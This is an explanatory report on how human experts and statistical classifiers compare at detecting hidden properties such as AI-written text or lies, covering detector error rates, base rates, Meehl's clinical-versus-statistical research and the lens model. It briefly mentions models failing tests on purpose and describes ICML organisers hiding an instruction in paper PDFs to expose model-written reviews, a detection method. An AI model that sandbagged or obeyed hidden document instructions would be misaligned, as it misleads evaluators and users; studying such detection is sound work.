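# Human experts and statistical classifiers at detecting hidden properties of AI outputs

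## The comparison and how it is scored

Some properties of an AI system's output are hidden and have to be inferred from indirect signs. Examples are whether a person or a language model (a program trained to predict and produce text) wrote a text, whether a fluent answer contains an error, and whether a model failed a test on purpose. A trained person can examine the output and decide, or a statistical procedure can compute a score from its measured features. Psychologists have compared these two methods since the 1950s, starting with clinicians' forecasts about patients, and researchers now run the same comparison on AI-written prose, synthetic medical images and language models that lie.

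In November 2025, both methods were used in one case. Graham Neubig, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, suspected that a machine had written some of the peer reviews of a paper he had submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference (Plagiarism Today, *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, 2025). The suspect reviews were unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses, according to Slashdot's summary of a report in *Nature*. Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan the conference's submissions, and Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, accepted. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the company's software labelled 15,899 reviews as fully AI-generated.

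Who wrote a review is a hidden property, a fact about an output or its source that is not visible in the output and must be inferred. The wordiness and the odd statistical requests were cues, the observable features that support inferring it. Neubig acted as a judge, a person who decides from the cues whether the property is present. Pangram's software is a statistical classifier, a rule fitted to labelled examples that turns measured cues into a score or a yes/no decision.

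The ICLR case lacks ground truth, the known correct label against which to score both judge and classifier. Nobody knows for certain who wrote those 15,899 reviews, so the 21% is a classifier's output and could be too high or too low. It is fairly safe to assume that humans wrote the reviews from 2022, and when Emi ran the software on those, it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. That is some evidence against false alarms, but it comes from the vendor and cannot show how many AI-written reviews the software missed.

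The organisers of another conference, ICML, arranged for ground truth in advance. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how they hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, where a language model would see it but a human reader would not. The instruction was to work two particular phrases into the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a dictionary of 170,000, so the probability of a chance match on a given pair was less than one in ten billion. They used the phrases to identify 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by reviewers who had agreed not to use language models at all, and a person checked each one. A match is strong evidence that a model was used, but a review without the phrases may still be a model's work, because a reviewer who spotted the instruction or rewrote the text would escape detection, and some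 models ignored the instruction in trials. In most experiments, researchers avoid this problem by building the test set themselves, having a model write some of the texts and taking the others from human authors.

### Kinds of classifier

Studies use "classifier" or "detector" for programs that have little in common. The simplest kind measures a few cues and adds them up with weights:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

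For example, x₁ might be the length of a review and x₂ the number of bold headings that end in a colon, which Emi lists among the marks of AI-written reviews. Logistic regression, a standard version, converts the sum into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and uses the weights that make these probabilities best fit the labelled examples. Anyone can inspect the weights afterwards. In *Clinstix*, a set of lecture notes on the older psychological literature, Vrieze (2016) contrasts such a formula, which always returns the same answer for the same input, with a clinician who combines the data "in one's head". Some detectors of AI text fit even less. They compute a score from the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word, and use the labelled examples mostly to set the cutoff between human and AI text.

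Large trained detectors, such as Pangram's, are neural networks that learn their own cues from large numbers of labelled texts. They tend to be more accurate, but nobody can list the cues they use.

A researcher can also paste the text into a general-purpose chatbot and ask for a verdict. The chatbot is only loosely a statistical classifier, because nobody has fitted it to labelled examples for this task. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, point out that a prompted model returns a label in words and no score, so the experimenter can't make it stricter or more lenient by a known amount. People who outperform a chatbot might not outperform a trained detector, or even a weighted sum.

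### Error rates and thresholds

A judge or classifier can miss a case that has the property or flag one that doesn't. Sensitivity, which many papers call the true-positive rate, is the share of cases with the property that are flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of cases without the property that are flagged. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, report the false-negative rate instead of sensitivity; it equals 100% minus sensitivity. A false-positive rate of 1% means that one in a hundred human-written texts is flagged. The share of flags that are wrong can be very different, because it is a share of the flagged texts rather than of the human-written ones.

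A classifier that produces scores needs a threshold, the score at which it flags an output. A higher threshold means fewer false accusations but more misses. *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of AI-text detectors on disaster-related posts, uses both common methods of choosing one. The first picks the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. The second caps the false-positive rate at 5% or 1% and picks the threshold with the highest sensitivity within that cap. Jabarian and Imas favour a cap that the institution sets according to how many false accusations it can tolerate. They found that Pangram was the only tool they tested that met a strict cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy.

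Moving the threshold can't separate cases whose scores overlap. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested a range of thresholds on scientific abstracts. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the share of AI rewrites it missed from 10.5% to 13.5%, yet it still flagged about 80% of the abstracts that a model had only lightly edited. Whether those flags are errors depends on whether the hidden property is that a model wrote the text or that a model wrote or edited it, so researchers need to define the property before scoring experts or classifiers.

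Studies often summarize results with balanced accuracy or AUC (area under the curve). Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and the share of cases without the property that are correctly left unflagged. One detector in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) had a sensitivity of 78.85% and a false-positive rate of 4.95%, so its balanced accuracy was (78.85 + 95.05)/2 = 86.95%. AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random case with the property gets a higher score than a random case without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

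AUC can mislead when a classifier is compared with a human. A reader who answers yes or no produces a single pair of error rates, for which AUC equals balanced accuracy (counting ties as half). A classifier's AUC is calculated across all thresholds and is usually higher than its balanced accuracy at any one of them. Comparing a classifier's AUC with a reader's percentage of correct answers therefore favors the classifier. A better method is to set the classifier's threshold so that it produces as many false positives as the reader, then compare how many cases each correctly detects.

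### When the property is rare

These figures alone don't show how likely a flag is to be right, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that have the property. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 10,000 outputs have the hidden property. A human reviewer has 70% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, and a classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate.

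| | Reviewer | Classifier | Rule that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 70 | 90 | 0 |
| False flags | 990 | 99 | 0 |
| All flags | 1,060 | 189 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are right | 6.6% | 47.6% | – |
| Accuracy | 89.8% | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.0% | 94.5% | 50.0% |

The reviewer's 70% and 10% sound respectable, and yet more than nine in ten of the reviewer's flags are wrong, because 10% of 9,900 innocent cases is a much bigger number than 70% of 100 guilty ones. Even the classifier is wrong slightly more often than right when it raises a flag. The general formula is

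share of flags that are right = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Plain accuracy, the percentage of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide here, as the accuracy row shows. A rule that never flags anything is right 99% of the time and scores higher than both contestants, but it catches nothing. Wheeler argues in *Pangram is good* that a detector's accuracy also can't be known outside a constructed test set, because nobody knows the true share of AI writing there. The two error rates carry over better to other settings, though they too can change with the material.

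A base rate of 1% is plausible, since that is roughly the share of reviews that ICML's hidden phrases exposed (the true share may well have been higher). Experiments tend to use a much higher rate. Russell and colleagues, for example, gave their readers batches of 30 human-written and 30 AI-generated articles. With that even split, 87.5% of the flags raised by the invented reviewer above would be correct, instead of 6.6%, even though the reviewer's skill is the same.

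### What a fair comparison needs

In a 1989 paper condensed by CogSci Summaries, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl set two conditions for comparing clinicians with formulas. Both must judge each case from the same data, and the formula must be tested on cases that were not used to build it. The paper does not require both to have the same prior experience, so a clinician may draw on years of seeing patients and a formula on a table of past outcomes.

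The ICLR episode fails the first condition because Neubig knew his own manuscript and could tell whether a reviewer's request made sense for it, whereas Pangram's software worked from the text of the review. Classifiers can also have information that people lack. A linear probe, a simple classifier fitted to a language model's internal activations, uses signals that no reader of the output ever sees. These unequal comparisons can still help someone choose which method to deploy, but they can't show which side makes better use of the cues. How the test is run matters too, and *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) says people and AI systems should get the same instructions, response format and tools.

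The second condition is that the classifier be tested on held-out data, meaning labelled cases that were not used to fit it. Otherwise it can score well by effectively memorising the answers. *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* cites a review in which 80% of medical-imaging algorithms did worse on external data, 24% of them by more than 10%. *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning in medical imaging*, a survey of studies in that field, found that many had no separate external test set and only a few tested the algorithm and clinicians on the same cases.

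The same rule applies to the threshold. A researcher who picks it after seeing the test results gives the classifier a correction that the human readers didn't get. Even when fixed beforehand, a threshold that suits one kind of material may not suit another. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then applied them to passages of 10. The false-positive rate rose to 29% for a detector named Binoculars and fell to 1% for a simpler score based on word probabilities. *IdeaLens* (2026) sensibly fixes the threshold on 80,000 human-written documents and then reports the actual false-positive rate in each new test.

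The human and machine sides of the comparison should also be alike. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, criticise a claim that a classifier had surpassed people at labelling images, because the human side consisted of one annotator. A panel's majority vote, on the other hand, can overstate how well individuals perform. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time. In Russell and colleagues' study, the five best readers individually caught between 59.3% and 97.3% of the AI-generated articles, and their majority vote caught 99.3%. The vote is the right figure to compare with a single detector if an editor can pay five people per article, but the individual figures are more appropriate if the editor can pay only one.

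### Expertise in the subject and familiarity with AI output

"Expert" has two meanings in this literature. Domain expertise is professional knowledge of an output's subject. Familiarity with AI output is knowledge of how AI systems write or draw, which people mostly acquire by using them. A cardiologist may catch a wrong dose in a discharge letter without realising that a machine drafted it. A copyeditor who regularly edits chatbot prose might recognise the machine drafting at once but miss the wrong dose.

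In a study by Russell and colleagues, four readers did little better than chance at telling whether a person or an AI had written an article. Three of them worked with English for a living, as writers, editors or tutors, but had used language models a few times or never. The fourth worked in finance and used chatbots daily, though not for writing. The five strong readers, whom the study calls experts, used language models for writing tasks every week or every day.

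The study does not establish that familiarity with language models alone explains the strong readers' performance, because they were also editors, writers and language teachers. It included nobody who writes with chatbots constantly but has no professional background in language. Selection also played a part, since four of the five came from a pool of ten candidates who all had that background and used language models frequently, and the other six did not pass the researchers' screening tests.

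## Seventy years of comparisons between clinicians and formulas

In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about two ways of predicting outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole or whether a patient would recover. A psychologist could read a file of test scores, life history and interview notes, think the case over, perhaps discuss it with colleagues, and give an opinion. A clerk could instead enter some of the same facts into an equation, or look up in a table how often similar people had reoffended.

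Many of these questions are about the future, so they differ a little from the question of who wrote a text. But the judge still has to infer the answer from cues, and researchers can score both methods once they learn the outcome.

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meehl found about 20 studies that met the two conditions for a fair comparison, equal data and held-out cases. The formula tied or won in all of them, according to a 1996 review by Grove and Meehl, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. Mellers and colleagues write only that it "almost always" tied or won.

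Some of Meehl's critics replied that the contest was artificial, because a sensible clinician uses both methods. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work on the question, credits him with showing that the problem was real, since somebody has to decide which one to follow when the formula and the clinician disagree about a patient.

### The size of the advantage

By 2000 there were enough studies to average. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed 136 comparisons from research on human health and behaviour, and the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially ahead in 33% to 47% of the studies and the clinicians in 6% to 16%. That leaves roughly half the studies as ties. (Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, excerpted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical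 Prediction*, puts the clinicians' share of wins at no more than 5%, a little below the published range.)

Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) considered only mental-health practitioners. They found 67 studies from 56 years of research and calculated 92 effect sizes. In the most stringent subset, with 48 effect sizes, statistical methods were 13% more accurate than clinicians. The gap varied with the kind of prediction, the setting where the data were gathered, the type of formula and how much information the clinician had.

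These differences are small. If the 10% is a relative gain, a formula gets 66 cases in 100 right when a clinician gets 60. Mellers and colleagues give the average advantage in the 2000 analysis as d = 0.12. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and by convention even 0.2 is a small effect.

The case for formulas therefore rests more on how seldom they do clearly worse than clinicians than on the size of their lead. A formula also costs almost nothing to run once it exists, so an institution that finds the two methods equally accurate has a reason to prefer the formula.

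An average across studies can't explain why clinicians are less accurate than formulas. They might use the wrong cues, give the right cues the wrong weights, or apply good weights inconsistently. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure cue choice, weighting and consistency separately.

### The lens model

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at Berkeley, supplied the framework in the early 1950s. In his lens model, the judge sees the hidden property only through a set of cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with physicians who estimated the severity of patients' cancer from biopsy slides. The slides' features are the cues, and the number of months each patient survived is the measure of true severity. A researcher can relate the same features both to survival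 and to the physicians' estimates.

Suppose an editor rates how likely it is that a machine wrote each of 200 texts. The researcher has measured several cues in each text and knows whether a machine wrote it. The analysis has four steps.

1. Fit a weighted sum of the cues to the truth. The correlation between this sum and the truth is R_e, the task's predictability. It measures how much the cues reveal to anyone who weights them as well as possible.
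2. Fit another weighted sum of the same cues to the editor's ratings. The correlation between this sum and the ratings is R_s, the editor's consistency, or how closely the editor behaves like a fixed formula.
3. Correlate the two weighted sums with each other. The result is G, the editor's linear knowledge. It equals 1 when the editor's implicit weights order the texts exactly as the best weights do.
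4. Take what the sums failed to explain, both in the truth and in the ratings, and correlate these leftovers. The result is C. If C is positive, the editor knows something true that isn't in either sum.

The editor's achievement, r_a, is the correlation between the ratings and the truth. It follows from the four quantities:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

This is an algebraic identity, so it holds regardless of how people think. In an invented example, the editor has G = 0.8, R_e = 0.7, R_s = 0.8 and C = 0.

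| Who or what decides | Calculation | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| The editor | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.45 |
| A linear model of the editor | 0.8 × 0.7 × 1 | 0.56 |
| The best linear model | 1 × 0.7 × 1 | 0.70 |

The increase from 0.45 to 0.56 comes from removing inconsistency. The model of the editor reproduces the editor's judgments about which cues matter, including the mistaken ones, but applies them the same way to every text, whereas the editor gets tired or reacts to whatever came just before. A researcher can fit the model to the editor's ratings without knowing who wrote the texts, which could be useful in a case like the ICLR reviews.

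The improvement from 0.56 to 0.70 comes from replacing the wrong weights with weights fitted to ground-truth labels. Any further improvement has to come from better cues or from a rule that combines them other than by adding.

A low R_s can have causes other than sloppiness. The editor may notice a telltale phrase that the researcher didn't measure, or treat two cues as suspicious only when they occur together. Both would pull the ratings away from any weighted sum, and would raise C if the editor is right. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average C of 0.08 in earlier research. That value would raise the editor in the example from 0.45 to 0.48, still below the model's 0.56. The editor would do better than the model only if C were above 0.26.

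### Replacing the judge with a model of the judge

Psychologists use "bootstrapping" to mean replacing a judge with a statistical model of that judge's ratings (statisticians use the word for a method of resampling data). Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), a well-known early test, used the judgments of 29 clinicians who had rated whether patients were psychotic or neurotic from their scores on the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. The average clinician's ratings correlated 0.28 with the actual diagnosis, compared with 0.31 for the average model of a clinician.

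That is a gain of only 0.03, but the models were fitted entirely to the judgments of the clinicians they outperformed. Goldberg also found that the residuals on the two sides were correlated, so the clinicians had some valid knowledge that the weighted sums missed, but not enough to make up for the accuracy they lost through inconsistency.

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, asked how much the weights matter. He put every cue on the same scale, reversed cues where necessary so that higher values indicated the outcome, and added them with equal weights. He then compared this equal-weight model with the judges, with models of the judges, and with models whose weights were fitted to the actual outcomes and tested on held-out cases. The table gives his correlations for four tasks.

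| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's clinicians) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

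Equal weights beat the judges and their models in all four tasks, and beat the fitted weights in three. Those three tasks had only about a hundred cases each, so the fitted weights partly reflected chance patterns in the sample. The psychiatric task had 861 patients, enough to estimate the weights properly, and there the fitted weights did much better than equal weights.

Equal weights do well because the cues tend to be correlated. If applicants with good test scores usually have good undergraduate grades too, counting grades for two-thirds of the total instead of half has little effect on their ranking, though counting a cue in the wrong direction would have a large one.

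Dawes also tried random weights, fixing only the signs. These averaged 0.30, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.39 in the four tasks, about as good as the models of the judges in two tasks and better in the other two. The judge's useful contribution is knowing which cues to look at and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Bootstrapping doesn't seem to succeed by capturing the judge's sense of which cues matter most, since random weights do at least as well.

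The biopsy study supports this reading. Three pathologists rated nine features of each of 193 slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then gave each slide an overall severity rating. The overall rating had essentially no correlation with survival (−0.001). As Dawes recounts, however, a weighted sum of their feature ratings did predict survival. The pathologists could identify the relevant features but could not combine them into a useful overall rating. Mellers and colleagues note that several scholars have proposed having people choose the cues and a model combine them.

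### Experts and novices

Experience might make judgments more consistent. In *Determinants of Linear Judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2008) analysed lens model statistics for 249 tasks from 86 articles and found that expertise went with slightly lower achievement. But Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this analysis did not account for experts and novices working in different fields, where an expert might have a harder task, such as predicting violence, than a student predicting sales.

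Kaufmann and colleagues tried to separate the two. They gathered 31 studies with 49 tasks, excluding any in which judges received feedback during the task, reasoning that managers and doctors seldom get much feedback in ordinary work. Judgments correlated 0.39 with the truth on average, but this varied widely by field, from 0.22 in psychology to about 0.40 in education and medicine and 0.50 in business. Experts and students were nearly equally accurate overall, though they reached that accuracy in different ways.

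| | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement (r_a) | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Linear knowledge (G) | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Consistency (R_s) | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Task predictability (R_e) | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Linear model of the judge (G × R_e) | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Gain from using the model | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The last two rows are calculated from the others. Replacing people with models of themselves helped students more than experts, who gained almost nothing because they were more consistent and there was less error to remove. The experts' lower G is harder to interpret because their tasks were also less predictable.

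The comparison between experts and students is weak because only one study in the set gave both groups the same tasks. In that study, two experts and two students forecast the weather, and all four predicted temperature so well (a correlation of 0.96) that a model could improve little on their forecasts.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), a larger follow-up, covers 35 studies and 52 tasks. Models of the judges outperformed the judges themselves by 0.07 on average, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.13. The models did better in 42 tasks and the same or worse in ten. Their advantage was again larger over novices (0.12) than over experts (0.03), and the confidence interval for experts includes zero.

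One of the ten exceptions is close to this report's subject. Six experienced polygraph examiners read the charts of people who had or had not committed a theft, and judged who was telling the truth. Their judgments were poor, with a correlation of 0.23 with the truth, but the correlation for linear models of those judgments was 0.06 lower. The examiners apparently used some valid information that a weighted sum couldn't capture.

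Kaufmann and Wittmann repeat the analysis with figures corrected for measurement error and report the opposite pattern, with experts gaining 0.22 and novices 0.17. They probably swapped the two columns by mistake. The same table lists uncorrected gains of 0.13 for experts and 0.02 for novices, which are the values calculated above with the groups swapped. Applying the same calculation to the corrected components in the 2013 paper likewise gives 0.17 for experts and 0.22 for students. If the columns were swapped, novices gain more with or without the correction.

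The corrected gain for all judges together, 0.23, is a corrected figure for the models (0.62) minus the judges' uncorrected achievement (0.39). If the judges' achievement is also corrected, to 0.45, the gain falls to 0.17. Even that overstates the models' advantage, because the correction treats some of the judges' unreliability as a measurement problem, although an unreliable judge makes real mistakes. For someone deciding whether to replace a judge, a better estimate of the gain is about 0.07.

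These results are for models *of* judges. Models fitted to the truth have more room to improve, since the average R_e was 0.73 against the judges' 0.39. But R_e was calculated on the same cases used to fit the weights. In Dawes's figures for student grades, the best-fitting weights reached 0.69 on the original cases and 0.57 on held-out cases.

### Broken legs and missing information

Meehl himself supplied the most famous argument for the clinician. In his example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, calculated from his age, subject and personality. Then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that the data used to build it contained few or none.

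Judgments about AI output have broken-leg cases too, such as the phrases that ICML's organisers hid in their PDFs. A weighted sum of word counts and sentence lengths would not detect these phrases, but a person who recognised them in a text could be almost certain that a language model had been used.

However, people often see broken legs where there are none. In an invented example, a formula gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, and a clinician may overrule it. In ten cases there is a real broken leg and the clinician corrects the formula's mistake, which raises the total to 710. But the clinician also overrules the formula in 90 other cases that merely feel special. If the formula was right in 63 of those and wrong in 27, the total drops to 674. At that rate, 25 such overrules would be enough to cancel the gain from the ten good ones.

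So the argument needs more than the existence of decisive facts. The person also has to recognise them reliably and leave the formula alone the rest of the time. A real broken leg is easy to verify, and its effect on cinema-going is not in doubt. A clinician's feeling that a patient seems unusually evasive has neither advantage. In the lens model, successful use of such facts would show up in C, which is usually small. That is an average, however, and a low average is what one would expect if decisive facts are rare. It doesn't tell anyone to ignore one that turns up. (People also reject a model's verdict for worse reasons than broken legs.)

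Another complaint, which has some merit, is that the experiments deprive judges of what they normally rely on. Kaufmann and Wittmann say that most of the judgments in their set came from paper profiles, which are written descriptions of a case reduced to a few cues. A psychiatrist who usually talks to patients might well do badly with a sheet of numbers. Giving the clinician and the formula the same data keeps the comparison fair, but it also keeps the clinician from finding cues that the researcher didn't think of.

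More information has not generally helped the judges, though. Grove and colleagues' 2000 analysis found that clinicians did relatively worse when they had material from interviews. The pathologists had real slides, but their overall ratings still did not predict survival. Extra information adds noise, and an impression from an interview can easily outweigh a dull but more informative test score.

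In some fields, it is also possible for the formula to lack data. Mellers and colleagues describe intelligence analysts who have to predict the consequences of the Syrian civil war. A psychiatric formula can draw on thousands of earlier patients, but the other civil wars that might serve as examples are few and very different from one another. Nobody can fit good weights to so few cases, so human forecasters do most of the forecasting.

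### Diagnostic rules that don't beat doctors

The evidence least favorable to formulas comes from ordinary medicine. A clinical prediction rule is a formula or checklist that uses a few findings to estimate whether a patient has a disease. In *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015) found 31 studies that tested such rules and doctors' judgment on the same patients. The studies covered 13 conditions and included 46 comparisons. The researchers concluded that the rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment".

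Their main measure was the share of missed diagnoses among the patients whom the rule or the doctor had cleared:

- In 36 comparisons this share was similar for both. In nine of the 36, the rule also cleared more patients, which counts in its favour.
- In eight comparisons the rule missed more. In two of these it made up for that with fewer false alarms, and in the other six it did not.
- In two comparisons the rule missed less but raised more false alarms.

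There was no comparison in which the rule both missed less and cleared more patients.

This is less of a contradiction than it first appears, since about half of the studies in the 2000 analysis were ties as well. The six comparisons in which the rule was simply worse are 13% of the total, within the 6% to 16% of studies that clinicians won there. The difference is on the other side. The rules had a clear advantage in nine comparisons, or 20%, well below the 33% to 47% in the older literature. (The two reviews define a win differently, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.)

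The doctors in these studies worked under better conditions than many of the judges in the lens model research. They dealt with actual patients, and in 33 of the 46 comparisons they recorded their findings in a structured way, which may have included the items that the rule used. Doctors probably judge better when a form lists each relevant sign to check. The rules were given the harder kind of test, on patients from a different time, place or setting from those used to develop them.

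Sanders and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to thresholds. One of their studies followed 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lungs. The PERC rule caught 96% of the clots, and the doctors caught 71%. But PERC correctly cleared only 25% of the patients who had no clot, while the doctors cleared 69%. The doctors in effect used a higher threshold, because they counted a patient as low-risk at any probability of a clot below 15%. Which threshold is better depends on how much worse it is to miss a clot than to send a healthy patient for a scan.

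Sanders and colleagues rated 27 of the 31 studies as having a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. In many, researchers worked out the rule's result afterwards and may already have known the diagnosis. That would bias the results in the rules' favor, so better studies might find that the rules perform worse.

When a rule and doctors do operate at similar thresholds, their accuracy can be almost the same. Among 7,940 patients with a suspected clot, the Wells score, another rule for the same condition, flagged 68% of those who had a clot and correctly cleared 72% of those who didn't. Doctors flagged 69% and cleared 70%. However, one item in the Wells score is the doctor's own opinion on whether another diagnosis is more likely, so part of the score's accuracy comes from the judgment it is being compared with.

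## Detecting lies in reviews and interview transcripts

Doctors often matched the diagnostic rules, but people are barely better than chance at detecting lies. Some text classifiers have reached accuracies of 90% or more. Part of the gap between people and classifiers comes from how researchers collected the lies.

### Invented hotel reviews

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues collected 800 positive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, half of them invented. They paid 400 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a dollar each to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department and write a realistic review as if they had been a guest. The 400 genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor. The researchers left out first-time reviewers, whose posts are more likely to be fake, and chose reviews about as long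 as the invented ones.

Three undergraduates volunteered to judge 160 of the reviews, half of them fake. (The researchers had first tried Mechanical Turk workers as judges, but some of them seemed to click at random to finish sooner.)

| | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Genuine reviews flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 61.9% | 36.3% | 12.5% |
| Judge 2 | 56.9% | 18.8% | 5.0% |
| Judge 3 | 53.1% | 36.3% | 30.0% |
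| Majority vote of the three | 58.1% | 23.8% | 7.5% |
| Flag if any of the three does | 60.6% | 61.3% | 40.0% |
| Best word-based classifier | 89.8% | 89.8% | 10.2% |

Only Judge 1 did significantly better than chance. The students rarely agreed about which reviews were fake. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.11, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Voting didn't help, because each student missed most of the fakes and two students seldom flagged the same one.

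All three students had a truth bias, meaning they called reviews honest more often than they should have. Judge 2 flagged fewer than 12% of the reviews as fake. When the researchers told judges beforehand how many reviews were fake, the bias shrank but accuracy stayed about the same.

Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, explain truth bias with Timothy Levine's truth-default theory. People assume honesty until something makes them suspicious, because most people are honest most of the time and a few prolific liars tell most of the lies. This assumption is reasonable where lies are rare. If only 5% of reviews were fake and the error rates in the table still held, Judge 2 would be right 91.2% of the time and the classifier 89.8%. But Judge 2 would still miss four in five fakes, and only 17% of the reviews Judge 2 flagged would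 be fake, compared with 32% of those the classifier flagged.

Judge 1 is a fairer comparison for the classifier, since both flagged a similar share of genuine reviews as fake. The classifier caught about two and a half times the share of fakes that Judge 1 did. The comparison is inexact because Judge 1's figures come from 160 reviews and the classifier's from all 800.

### How the words add up

Ott and colleagues tried several kinds of cue. The frequencies of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech gave an accuracy of 73.0%. LIWC, a program that psychologists use to sort about 4,500 keywords into 80 categories such as family or positive emotion, gave 76.8%. Counts of single words gave 88.4%, and adding word pairs and the LIWC categories raised this only to 89.8%.

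One of the two methods that they used to weigh the words, naive Bayes, is simple enough to do by hand. First, divide each word's frequency in the fake training reviews by its frequency in the genuine ones. The result is the word's likelihood ratio, and a ratio above 1 is evidence of a fake. Then multiply the ratios of all the words in a new review:

odds of a fake = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × LR₃ × …

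The prior odds are the base rate expressed as odds. In an invented example, a review contains three informative words: "husband" with a ratio of 2, "luxury" with 1.5 and "bathroom" with 0.8. Their product is 2 × 1.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. If half of all reviews are fake, the prior odds are 1, so the odds of a fake are 2.4 to 1 and the probability is 2.4/3.4, or 71%. If only one review in ten is fake, the prior odds are 1/9 and the same three words give a probability of 21%.

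Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log(prior odds) + log LR₁ + log LR₂ + log LR₃ + …

Naive Bayes is therefore another weighted sum of cues, in which each word's weight is the logarithm of its ratio. It is called "naive" because it treats words as independent within each class of review. But "my" and "husband" often appear together, so the method counts what is largely one clue twice, and its probabilities end up too close to 0 or 1. The classification may well still be right, because double counting tends to exaggerate evidence without reversing it.

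Using single words, naive Bayes and a linear support vector machine each classified 88.4% of the reviews correctly. A linear support vector machine picks the weights that separate the two groups of reviews by the widest margin.

Among the words with the largest weights, "location", "floor", "bathroom", "small" and the dollar sign pointed to a genuine review, while "luxury", "experience", "vacation", "business", "husband" and "my" pointed to a fake one. These weights make sense, because people who haven't stayed in a hotel can't describe the room or what it cost from experience, so they are more likely to write about the trip and the people on it. Ott and colleagues cite other research in which liars had trouble making up spatial details.

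### What the classifier may have learned

Three untrained students are a weak comparison for the classifiers. They also had no examples to learn from, whereas each classifier had trained on 640 labelled reviews before its test. The classifiers could therefore learn quirks of this collection that the students had no chance to learn.

The fake and genuine reviews came from different groups of people. Paid workers wrote the fakes, with a hotel's name and website in front of them and at most 30 minutes to finish. TripAdvisor users who had posted before wrote the genuine reviews. A classifier could therefore do well by telling the two groups apart, without detecting lies. The word "bathroom" plausibly reflects a real stay, but "Chicago" and "Hilton", which were among the strongest signs of a fake, may only show that the writer was working from an assignment.

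Ott and colleagues tested each classifier on hotels it hadn't seen in training, so it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about particular hotels. But the reviews of those hotels came from the same two sources as the training reviews, so the classifier could still have learned to recognise the source rather than signs of lying. A better design would have the same people write both true and false reviews.

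A classifier that has learned about lying in general should also work on other kinds of text, but findings about the word "I" give reason to doubt that one trained on a single kind would. In earlier studies, liars used "I" less, which psychologists interpreted as distancing themselves from the lie. In the hotel reviews, it was one of the strongest signs of a fake, perhaps because the writers wanted to stress that they had been there. A classifier trained on one kind of text could therefore give "I" a weight with the wrong sign for another. Dawes's experiments with equal and random weights suggest that this does far more damage than a weight of the wrong size.

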